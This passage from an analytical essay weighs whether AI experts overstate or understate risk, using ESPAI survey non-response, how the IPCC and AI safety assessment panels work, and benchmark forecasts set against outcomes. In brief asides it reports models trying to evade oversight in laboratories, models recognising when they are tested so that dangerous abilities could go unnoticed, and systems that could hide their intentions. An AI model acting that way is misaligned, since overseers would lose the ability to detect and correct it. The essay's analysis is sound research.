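- Women were about two-thirds as likely as the average person to answer, and they expected less extreme outcomes in both directions. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to answer, but they gave a higher median for extinction, so their absence would make the survey's result too low.

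The third check is the best evidence that the 5% median didn't come from worried people being more likely to respond, since someone who has barely considered a topic is unlikely to fill in a long survey because of it. But it can't detect sceptics who refuse to take part, and Grace knows of a few. Based on a tiny informal poll, she guesses that they might make up 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks this unlikely.

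Her guess is too low to bring the median below 5%. A tenth of the 85% who didn't answer is 8.5% of everyone invited. If these refusers would all have given less than 5%, and everybody else resembled the respondents, about 53% of everyone invited would still have given at least 5%. If refusers were twice as common, that share would be 48% and the median would drop below 5%. So this evidence makes a large distortion unlikely, but the true median could easily be 3%.

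### The critics and Grace's reply

When the 2023 survey results came out in January 2024, headlines announced that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the survey. Grace told the magazine that people are interested in what AI researchers think about these things. In the FAQ, she responds at greater length to the complaints she hears most often.

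Some people complain that only a handful of respondents answered the questions about extinction, but Grace says this is a misreading. AI Impacts split the question into three versions and gave each respondent one at random, so the count for any one version looks small. Almost everyone who took the survey answered one of the three, as well as a separate question about extremely bad outcomes.

Another complaint is that the survey might be slanted to please funders who worry about AI. Grace replies that much of the money raised for the survey goes to paying respondents, so that people who don't care about the subject will answer too. She says it would be absurd to spend about $100,000 reducing a bias to please somebody who wants that bias. This is a reasonable defence of how AI Impacts recruits people, but it doesn't quite answer the worry about the wording, which could be slanted unintentionally.

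The most serious complaint is that AI researchers have no valid basis for putting numbers on such events. Grace half accepts this, saying that the forecasts are rough guesses and that nobody should act on the exact figures. But she argues that the survey disproves the earlier claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Non-response can't undermine that argument, because about 1,000 published AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, whatever the ones who didn't answer believe. The survey is therefore much better evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously than that the typical researcher puts it at 5%.

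### The same people, differently worded questions

ESPAI also shows how much wording matters, because it assigned the versions of the question at random and the groups were therefore alike on average. Changing "future AI advances" to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" raised the median from 5% to 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of the ways combined. Describing how the disaster would happen apparently makes it easier to imagine, and people then rate it as more likely. Adding a deadline of 100 years left the median at 5%.

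The same respondents were just as inconsistent about when AI would outperform people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. Since occupations are made up of tasks, those dates should be close together.

Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Some saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who simply gave a percentage.

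Grace doubts that AI researchers make this mistake, because someone who believed in a one-in-a-million chance and felt obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. She also points out that many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if all of them had meant a tiny number. These are good arguments that respondents didn't have tiny numbers in mind, but it is less clear that they had any number in mind. If a person has only a vague sense that something is possible but unlikely, a blank box for a percentage suggests an answer of a few per cent, while a list of rare events such as lightning strikes suggests a much smaller one. Neither format is better at showing what the person really thinks.

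Other surveys get different numbers too. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions that Zhang and colleagues found a median of 2% with a similar but not identical question.

The question also covers more than extinction. Grace chose the words "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to include anything that would effectively be the end of humanity. But some respondents wrote comments about other kinds of disaster, and she suspects that few of them put much of their probability on everybody dying. A headline that turns their 5% into a 5% chance of human extinction exaggerates what they said, even if their answers were accurate.

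### Who gets quoted

Most people never see surveys of experts, only the experts journalists choose. In September 2026, two days after Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, the news outlet Zeteo published a list of nine experts who thought AI could kill everyone very soon, in *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). The nine may all be right, but a list of people who hold a view doesn't show how common the view is. Of the 2,704 people who answered ESPAI's question about long-run outcomes in 2023, about 1,020 gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10% and about 1,140 gave it less than 5%, so a journalist could easily find nine people in either group.

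News coverage also selects among a survey's findings. Headlines in January 2024 reported the 5% chance of extinction. In the same survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and 55% of those asked said people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A headline based only on those findings, such as "AI researchers think the public has got the wrong idea", would have been equally selective.

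Like the attention that rewards people for speaking out, this selection should make experts sound more worried than they are. However, in the thread announcing his resignation, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, journalists pick unusually worried people, who then understate their fear. Readers could overestimate how many experts are worried while underestimating how worried those experts are.

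In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Sandle took it as a sign that unease had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. In ESPAI's 2023 round, only 35% had said that slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% had preferred faster progress. Much had happened in between, so a real change of mind is plausible. But the two questions differ, and a small majority could result from who chose to respond. If 55% of respondents wanted a slowdown, and such people were 1.25 times as likely to answer as everyone else, then most of the researchers invited didn't want one.

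## How climate assessors and AI risk assessors differ in position and procedure

Governments often rely on texts that a group of experts has written together. Unlike survey respondents, these experts have to agree with each other, and the evidence for the least-drama thesis is strongest for texts of this kind. AI now has two of them, the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, and the work of a United Nations panel, which he co-chairs. Whether they are likely to err toward understatement, as the IPCC sometimes did, depends on who writes them and how the writers work.

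### How the IPCC reaches a finding

Governments control the beginning and the end of an IPCC assessment, and scientists control most of the middle. Under the IPCC's (2018) procedures, member governments first agree on an outline. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and an elected Bureau chooses them. The Bureau can also pick experts whom nobody nominated, and it has to aim for a mix of scientific views, countries and experience. The physical science volume of the 2013 report had 209 lead authors and 50 review editors, according to Hicks and Ward.

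IPCC lead authors draft their chapters from published research. Other experts review the first draft, and governments join them in reviewing the second. The authors express uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary, in which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90% and "high confidence" means the evidence is strong and researchers mostly agree. Finally, government delegates approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, but they only have to "accept" the chapters as comprehensive, objective and balanced.

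A dramatic result that nobody can quantify well may never get into the first draft, because the authors have little published research to assess. They can use work that hasn't been through peer review, but only selectively. The simpler estimates of Antarctic ice loss were in this position before the 2007 report. If the result does get in but is new and comes from one research group, it will be rated low confidence, however serious it would be. Authors with only a few pages for politicians will prefer findings they are confident about.

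The authors then have to agree on the wording. The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues studied this process for the book *Discerning Experts* (2019), using interviews and the history of assessments of acid rain, the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet. In Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, they report that they found no fraud and little reason to doubt the assessments overall, but that scientists tend to underestimate how severe threats are and how fast they may develop. They attribute this partly to "univocality", a felt need to speak with a single voice. Many scientists fear that officials will mistake open disagreement for ignorance.

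Speaking with a single voice leads assessors to understate a risk only when the outlying estimates are mostly alarming, as they were for West Antarctica. Suppose nine authors think an ice sheet will add 10 to 30 centimetres to sea level, and a tenth author thinks it could add 150. All ten accept that 10 to 30 is possible and only one accepts 150, so they publish 10 to 30. If the tenth author had thought the ice sheet would grow, the same process would have left out a reassuring estimate.

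IPCC authors are supposed to describe competing views that have significant support, and the IPCC (2024) makes review editors responsible for ensuring that an annex describes any significant remaining differences. So speaking with one voice seems to be a habit that scientists keep up despite the rules, because they worry about how politicians will react. Experts who advise politicians about AI have the same reason to adopt it.

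Governments have the last chance to soften an IPCC summary. According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, delegates from 195 countries spent a week in 2023 arguing over the summary of the IPCC's synthesis report, and the United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakened it. Yet Galiani and colleagues found that the policymakers' summaries leaned toward the severe end of the technical summaries. Both can be true if the scientists' drafts lean severe and governments remove only part of that lean. Comparing the approved text with the review drafts, which the IPCC publishes, could test this.

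### The International AI Safety Report

The AI report began with the governments that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British government commissions it and houses its secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute, according to the think tank IISD. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), lists 33 writers besides the chair. Nineteen give a university, research institute or public agency as their affiliation, and the other 14 work independently or for think tanks, non-profits and small research groups. None gives a company that builds leading AI models.

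Governments have much less control over the International AI Safety Report than over an IPCC summary. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, which gave "technical feedback only". The published list of nominators includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. Companies also reviewed the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers considered all the comments but had full discretion over which to use and what the final text said.

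Governments approve IPCC summaries line by line and can weaken sentences as they do so. An AI risk assessment without this step should avoid one cause of understatement in climate reports. But no government has agreed to its text, whereas a country that approved an IPCC summary can't easily call it alarmist afterwards.

Bengio and colleagues also handle disagreement differently. They report that some experts think loss of control, meaning AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, could plausibly lead to outcomes as extreme as human extinction. Others don't, because they think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues conclude that loss of control is a risk "with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity" and give no probability.

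It is hard to see how AI risk assessors could have given a likelihood range by the IPCC's method, because LeCun's and Hinton's figures are so far apart that no range would suit both. Reporting both camps avoids presenting a single view, but "some" and "others" don't tell a reader whether the camps are equally large. Nor can anyone check "uncertain likelihood" against what happens. An assessment without a number can't be measurably too high or too low, but it can still leave readers more or less worried than its writers are.

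### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues built their report around what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers may lock in ineffective or harmful rules if they act early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence.

Suppose a disaster would cost $50 billion and has a 5% chance of happening, and a $1 billion rule would prevent it. Never acting would cost $2.5 billion on average, so acting now is better. If proof were certain to arrive before the disaster, waiting for it would be better still, costing only $50 million on average, because the government would pay for the rule only 5% of the time. But if proof had only a 50% chance of arriving in time, waiting would cost about $1.3 billion on average, more than acting now. In this example, waiting costs less than acting now only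 if proof has more than about a 61% chance of arriving in time.

The case for waiting is stronger if nobody yet knows which rule would work. If an early rule has only an even chance of preventing the disaster, acting now costs $2.25 billion on average, and waiting is better again provided that the evidence would also show which rule works. The choice depends mainly on how much warning people expect. Waiting is reasonable for someone who thinks that AI will cause small accidents before large ones, but not for someone who thinks that a capable system could hide its intentions until it was too late to stop it.

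In 2007, the IPCC left thinly evidenced risks out of its main estimate. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, limited the 2026 edition of their report to "emerging risks", those that arise from the most advanced AI, because the science is thinnest there. They dropped topics covered in the first edition, such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. This choice pushes toward alarm, since readers get 100-odd pages mainly about what could go wrong with the most advanced AI, though the wording is restrained.

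Parts of the report by Bengio and colleagues were soon out of date. They used evidence published before December 2025, and wrote that long-term autonomous operation was not yet feasible and that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Estimates of how long that task length takes to double range from four to seven months, so after a year the half-hour figure would be too low by a factor of three to eight. A similar lag hardly matters for sea level, which rises less than half a centimetre a year, but for AI capabilities it produces understatement even if every author is candid. Bengio's team tried to shorten the lag by publishing two brief updates between the first and second editions.

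In February, the 2026 edition concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. That may still have been strictly true after the attack on Hugging Face in July, because the edition used the term for situations with no clear path to regaining control. But it also said that when systems tried to evade oversight in laboratories, they typically failed in basic ways or got caught, which made the danger seem more distant than it was.

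### Sentences that everyone can sign

The other collective assessor is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. According to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, the panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. They wrote their preliminary report in three months. The report represents a "broad consensus", but no member has to endorse every point.

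| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' main power | Agree on the outline, approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers who comment | Appoint members, set the mandate |
| Uncertainty | Fixed scale of terms | Mostly ordinary words | Mostly ordinary words |
| Disagreement | Competing views in the text, remaining differences in an annex | Rival camps in the text | Members may dissent from single points |
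| Time to write | Several years | About a year | Three months |

Governments can keep a danger out of an assessment by limiting its scope, without editing its text. The General Assembly limited the UN panel to non-military matters, so the panel's report doesn't cover autonomous weapons. The panel also treats the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse as outside its mandate. Anyone who took the report for a complete account of AI's dangers would underestimate them, however frank the scientists were.

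In the executive summary, the panel wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and people's ability to manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents won't violate instructions. Bengio made a broader claim in the press release (quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026), saying that science can't guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. Le Poidevin reported Bengio's claim for Reuters as the panel's warning, and eWeek called it a "startling conclusion".

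The statement that nobody can guarantee safety isn't startling if taken literally. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% can agree with it, and so can someone who puts it at 50%, which is probably why a large committee can accept such wording. But the wording also reverses the burden of proof that Brysse and colleagues describe, because it requires the person making the reassuring claim to prove it. It commits its writers to almost nothing and can still frighten readers, so the same sentence may understate what the more worried members believe and overstate, to the public, what the panel found.

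Bengio goes much further when he speaks for himself. In September 2026, he told the UN Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). At another UN event that month, according to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), he said that if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment, it is "almost certain" that some AIs will get through people's defences.

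"Almost certain" and "uncertain likelihood" are compatible. His September claim is conditional, and someone who gives its conditions a 20% chance of holding could accept it and still put the unconditional risk below 20%. The July attacks also happened between the two statements. Even so, his claim is far more alarming than the report, for which he had ultimate responsibility. This suggests that writing with others moderated him more than he alarmed them, though it doesn't show whether his view or the report's is closer to the truth.

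The two AI assessments agree on much, including the evidence dilemma, but their agreement is weak corroboration. The UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for the dilemma. Besides Bengio, at least two panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers on that report.

### Who the assessors are

Most IPCC authors are scientists employed by universities or public research institutes, and the IPCC doesn't pay them. Their income depends little on whether they project 30 or 60 centimetres of sea level rise, so the pressures on them come mainly from colleagues and politicians and are similar for all of them. If those pressures distort their estimates, most of the estimates should be off in the same direction, and adding more authors won't correct the error.

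People who assess AI risk are in more varied positions than climate assessors. According to the UN panel, companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. Many of the people with first-hand experience therefore work for companies and may own shares in them. Those companies have an incentive to overstate their products' capabilities and understate the dangers of current ones.

Academics can have industry ties too. A professor may need a company's computing power or early access to its models, or may have students who want jobs there. These ties would discourage embarrassing that particular company, but not giving general warnings about the future. The contributor list of the International AI Safety Report gives writers' affiliations but not their shareholdings, consulting fees or grants, so readers can't tell from it how common such ties are among them.

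Staff of non-profits that exist to reduce AI risk are under pressure toward high estimates. But many of them also want officials to listen, and an official may ignore someone who sounds hysterical, so I expect them to hold high estimates and express them mildly in policy documents. Independent writers have no employer or committee to restrain them, but those who live on subscriptions have to keep their readers. That should lead them to overstate the risk if their readers are worried about AI and understate it if their readers are scornful of such worries.

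Including people from all these positions protects against a shared bias better than having 200 people in the same position. Bengio's senior advisers included both Hinton and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who argues that AI is a normal technology. But opposite biases don't necessarily cancel. If the true risk is 3%, and half the experts triple it to 9% while the other half divide it by three to get 1%, the average is 5%. A small probability can be overestimated by much more than it can be underestimated, so the mean of a divided group can overstate a small risk even if the two camps are equally large and equally biased. The geometric mean (the square root of 9 times 1) would give the correct 3% here, but only because the biases are equal.

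### Unequal access to evidence

Climate scientists and their critics work from mostly the same evidence. Anyone can look up satellite and tide gauge records, and the IPCC publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' replies. By contrast, AI companies know a great deal about their models that assessors don't. The UN panel reports that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, although the law requires some disclosures. Outsiders can question a model, but they need the company's permission to look inside it for signs of dishonesty.

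Outsiders are least able to test the strongest models. The UN panel notes that leading developers have started to restrict models that exceed their own risk thresholds. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, so that its capabilities could be assessed before the public launch on 9 July. During such a preview, company staff, officials and chosen partners know the most about the model. Independent academics have to rely on what they hear or on older models, so they should tend to underestimate what the newest systems can do.

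It is less clear whether they also underestimate the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that test scores often exaggerate how useful a model is in real work, but also that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. An outsider who sees only test scores may therefore overestimate how useful a model is at work and underestimate how dangerous it could be outside tests.

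A company's control over evidence could also bias assessments either way. If a company publishes only its reassuring results, outsiders will underestimate the risk. But it could withhold details of an attack that its safeguards stopped, to avoid helping other attackers, and outsiders would then have too little evidence that safeguards work. Wider access would reduce both errors, so Amodei's offer to give evaluators the same access as employees is useful, even if it covers only his own company.

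### Errors in both directions at once

Suppose five experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 40%. In a joint report, they can all agree that catastrophe is possible and that its likelihood is uncertain. A minister may take this to mean that the risk is small. A journalist looking for an interview will probably call the expert who said 40%. If the true figure is 5%, the minister's estimate will be too low and the journalist's readers will get one eight times the true figure, even though all five experts gave honest estimates.

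The minister and the newspaper reader could then accuse "the experts" of hype and of timidity, each with some evidence. To find out which error is larger, researchers could anonymously ask the 33 writers of the International AI Safety Report for their own probabilities, and ask policymakers for theirs before and after reading it. If policymakers still gave much lower figures than the writers after reading the report, it would be understating its writers' beliefs, whatever the true risk is.

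## Forecasts of AI capabilities compared with what happened

Asking the 33 writers of the International AI Safety Report for their own probabilities would show whether the text matches their beliefs, but checking whether those beliefs are right requires outcomes. Outcomes come soonest for capability forecasts, because companies release new models every few months and somebody tests them. Most capability forecasts collected since 2022 were too low, but by very different amounts. Some forecasters were off by less than a point on a test score, while AI researchers were off by almost three decades on when AI would solve a famous mathematical problem.

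### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT, a tournament that brought together domain experts and superforecasters. Over four months, participants deliberated in four stages and answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. According to Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, it rewarded persuasive reasons as well as accurate predictions.

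The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that the two groups gave to four results that AI later achieved. Three were scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), and the fourth was a gold-level performance in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
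|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we count each outcome as 1, the average signed error is +0.75 for the experts and +0.90 for the superforecasters. These figures exaggerate how far both groups leaned low, because the forecasts seem to be probabilities of a result at least as good as the real one. Real results would land in the upper half of an unbiased forecaster's range about as often as in the lower half, so that forecaster's probabilities would average about 50% and the signed errors about +0.5. Both groups' errors are above that, so they still leaned low, and the superforecasters leaned much further than the experts.

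The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. So these forecasters weren't reluctant to predict technological progress in general. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

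Experts don't always predict AI progress better than other forecasters. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran contests in which forecasters predicted benchmark scores. In the 2023 contest, the forecasters' predictions were again too low, and those of AI experts were even lower, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

### Forecasters who already expected fast progress

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly through X and its newsletter. Epoch AI, a research institute that helped analyse the results, describes the respondents as fairly junior and fairly worried. Of the 73% who claimed some experience in AI, four-fifths had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10%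 chance that this would lead to something as bad as extinction.

Anyone who suspects worried people of believing the hype should expect this group to overshoot. Mostly they didn't.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |
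| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |

Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the ranges did, very close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts, although fewer than half of the respondents gave a usable range.

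The median FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly because of lucky timing. In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were far too low and those made after it were somewhat too high, so the errors partly cancelled. On Cybench, some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny, so they were forecasting what companies would disclose rather than what their models could do.

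### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, say they chose 339 experts whom policymakers would likely consult, including much-cited computer scientists, economists and technical staff at leading AI companies. About 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions.

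In the summer of 2025, the median expert predicted that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50%. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to Todd, a member of the panel. The experts' median forecast will therefore be at least 19 points too low, even if the score doesn't improve by 2030. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, so the best score came within 3 points of his 2030 forecast more than three years early.

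Experts also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But a commenter on the report pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and four earlier models had already solved three between them. A difference of two problems is weaker evidence of underestimation than the five-year gap in the forecast suggests.

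For the spring 2026 survey, the panel also forecast a "time horizon" measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of the software tasks, in hours of work for a human expert, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR measured a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

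### Mathematics

The largest errors were about mathematics. In the December 2024 round of ESPAI, AI Impacts asked conference authors when AI would solve a long-unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these in 2000, and people had solved only one. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd.

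In September 2026 OpenAI used an AI model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. The signed error is −28 years, which means the solution came 28 years earlier than forecast. Researchers therefore underestimated AI in this case.

Then on 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). djbinder points out in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) that the big news in mid-2025 had been that AI could match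 the best high school students.

Alpöge guided Claude's search, so that result is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone than the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems. Of the 372 results, 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases, so the model fully solved only about 6% of the problems it tried. But each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000, so a company could afford to do this more than once.

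Mathematicians were as surprised as one would expect from the forecasts. Tim Santens, a contributor to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had considered one of the theorems "complete science fiction". The strongest evidence probably comes from the 25 Fields medalists who signed the declaration that Tao (2026) published in September in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They were attacking AI companies for using mathematics as a benchmark and had no wish to promote the companies, yet they wrote that AI can solve major open problems in many fields.

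Few people seem to have expected mathematics to suit computers, though in hindsight one can argue that it always would, because a machine can check its own proofs. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas, but the gap turned out to be much smaller than he expected.

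The LEAP panel did somewhat better than the conference authors. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. The experts gave a 20.4% chance of this happening by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 20.5%.

The LEAP question also depended on the Clay Mathematics Institute recognising the solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication and until mathematicians generally accept the proof, which took seven years in the one earlier case, the Poincaré conjecture. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, told his colleagues in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that this rule may have lowered the forecasts for 2030. The question therefore hasn't resolved yet, and a panelist who foresaw the proofs of 2026 could reasonably have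 given well under 100% for 2030. But a two-year wait hardly matters for 2040, and a quarter of the experts gave less than 30% even for that date, so most of the shortfall must have come from doubts about AI.

### Forecasts that were too fast or about right

The best-known forecast to overestimate the speed of AI progress is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. In February 2026, two members of the project graded its predictions for 2025 by dividing the actual speed of progress on each measure by the predicted speed (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They estimated that overall progress ran at about 65% of the predicted speed, so what they expected in 12 months took about 18. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%, or 16 months.

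AI 2027's clearest overestimate was on SWE-bench Verified, which the AI Digest's respondents also overestimated. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo also found that AI was speeding up AI research less than they had predicted. Their forecast for METR's time horizon was either almost exactly right (progress was 1.04 times the predicted pace) or far too fast (0.66 times), depending on which version of the forecast is used, because the curve they originally published contained an error and didn't match their model.

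Todd points out that AI 2027 described the course its authors thought most likely, and that their median dates were later, so even they expected events to run somewhat behind the scenario. In the summer of 2025, the LEAP experts expected FrontierMath scores to take over four years to reach 75%, but AI passed that within about a year. By the same calculation, progress on this one benchmark ran at about four times the pace they predicted or more, a much bigger error than that of the people whom critics accused of hype.

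The forecasts in an older survey were about right. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school essay. Years later, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared their median forecasts with what happened and found six too early and six too late. Their forecast of 2023 for the essay was correct.

Grace repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, and this time Alexander counted nine milestones that came earlier than predicted and none that came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. ChatGPT reached five of them about three months after the survey, although the median forecasts had been four to ten years. Some milestones had already happened when the researchers answered. For example, they predicted that a program would beat a World Series of Poker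 champion in 2027, but one had done so in 2019.

Alexander suggests that AI researchers' forecasts got so much worse between 2016 and 2022 because researchers don't really forecast a date. Instead, they choose a number of years that sounds suitable, such as a few for an easy task and about fifty for a very hard one, and give the same number whenever somebody asks. Over those six years the typical predicted date moved three years later. It would not have moved if researchers had kept to the same date, and it would have moved six years if they had kept to the same number of years. If this explanation is right, the 2016 forecasts were accurate partly because AI happened to improve at the speed the researchers' habit implied.

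The experts' forecasts also look less accurate now than they did when Alexander assessed them. They expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, about forty years later than it did. Alexander couldn't have counted that as an error, because AI had not yet proved such theorems when he wrote.

### Why the forecasts were low

One cause is the assumption that progress is linear. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated how benchmark scores grow, and that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

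This is easiest to see with odds. If a model answers a share $p$ of the questions correctly, its odds of success are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Scores on many benchmarks rise slowly, then fast, then slowly again, roughly as they would if the odds of a correct answer multiplied by a constant factor in each period. Suppose the odds double every three months and the score starts at 2%. After three months it is about 4%. A forecaster who sees that gain of just under 2 points and expects the same gain every quarter will predict about 19% after nine quarters, when the actual score will be 91%.

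The same curve explains why forecasts for SWE-bench Verified could be too high. Scores had already passed 70%, where each doubling of the odds adds fewer points, but some respondents expected the steep part of the curve to continue to the top.

But even extending the right curve would have underestimated progress on FrontierMath, because progress sped up. During 2025 the best score rose from 24% to 40.7%, which means the odds of a correct answer slightly more than doubled. Another year at that rate would have brought the score to about 60% at the end of 2026. Instead, the odds rose more than twentyfold in nine months.

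Forecasters also doubted that a recent speed-up would last. Todd writes that in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one. The LEAP forecasts for METR's time horizon look even more cautious. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Though the experts may not have calculated it this way, that is about what the slowest of the usual growth estimates, a doubling every seven months, gives when starting from 1.5 hours in April. The fastest estimate, a doubling every four months, gives 6.4 hours.

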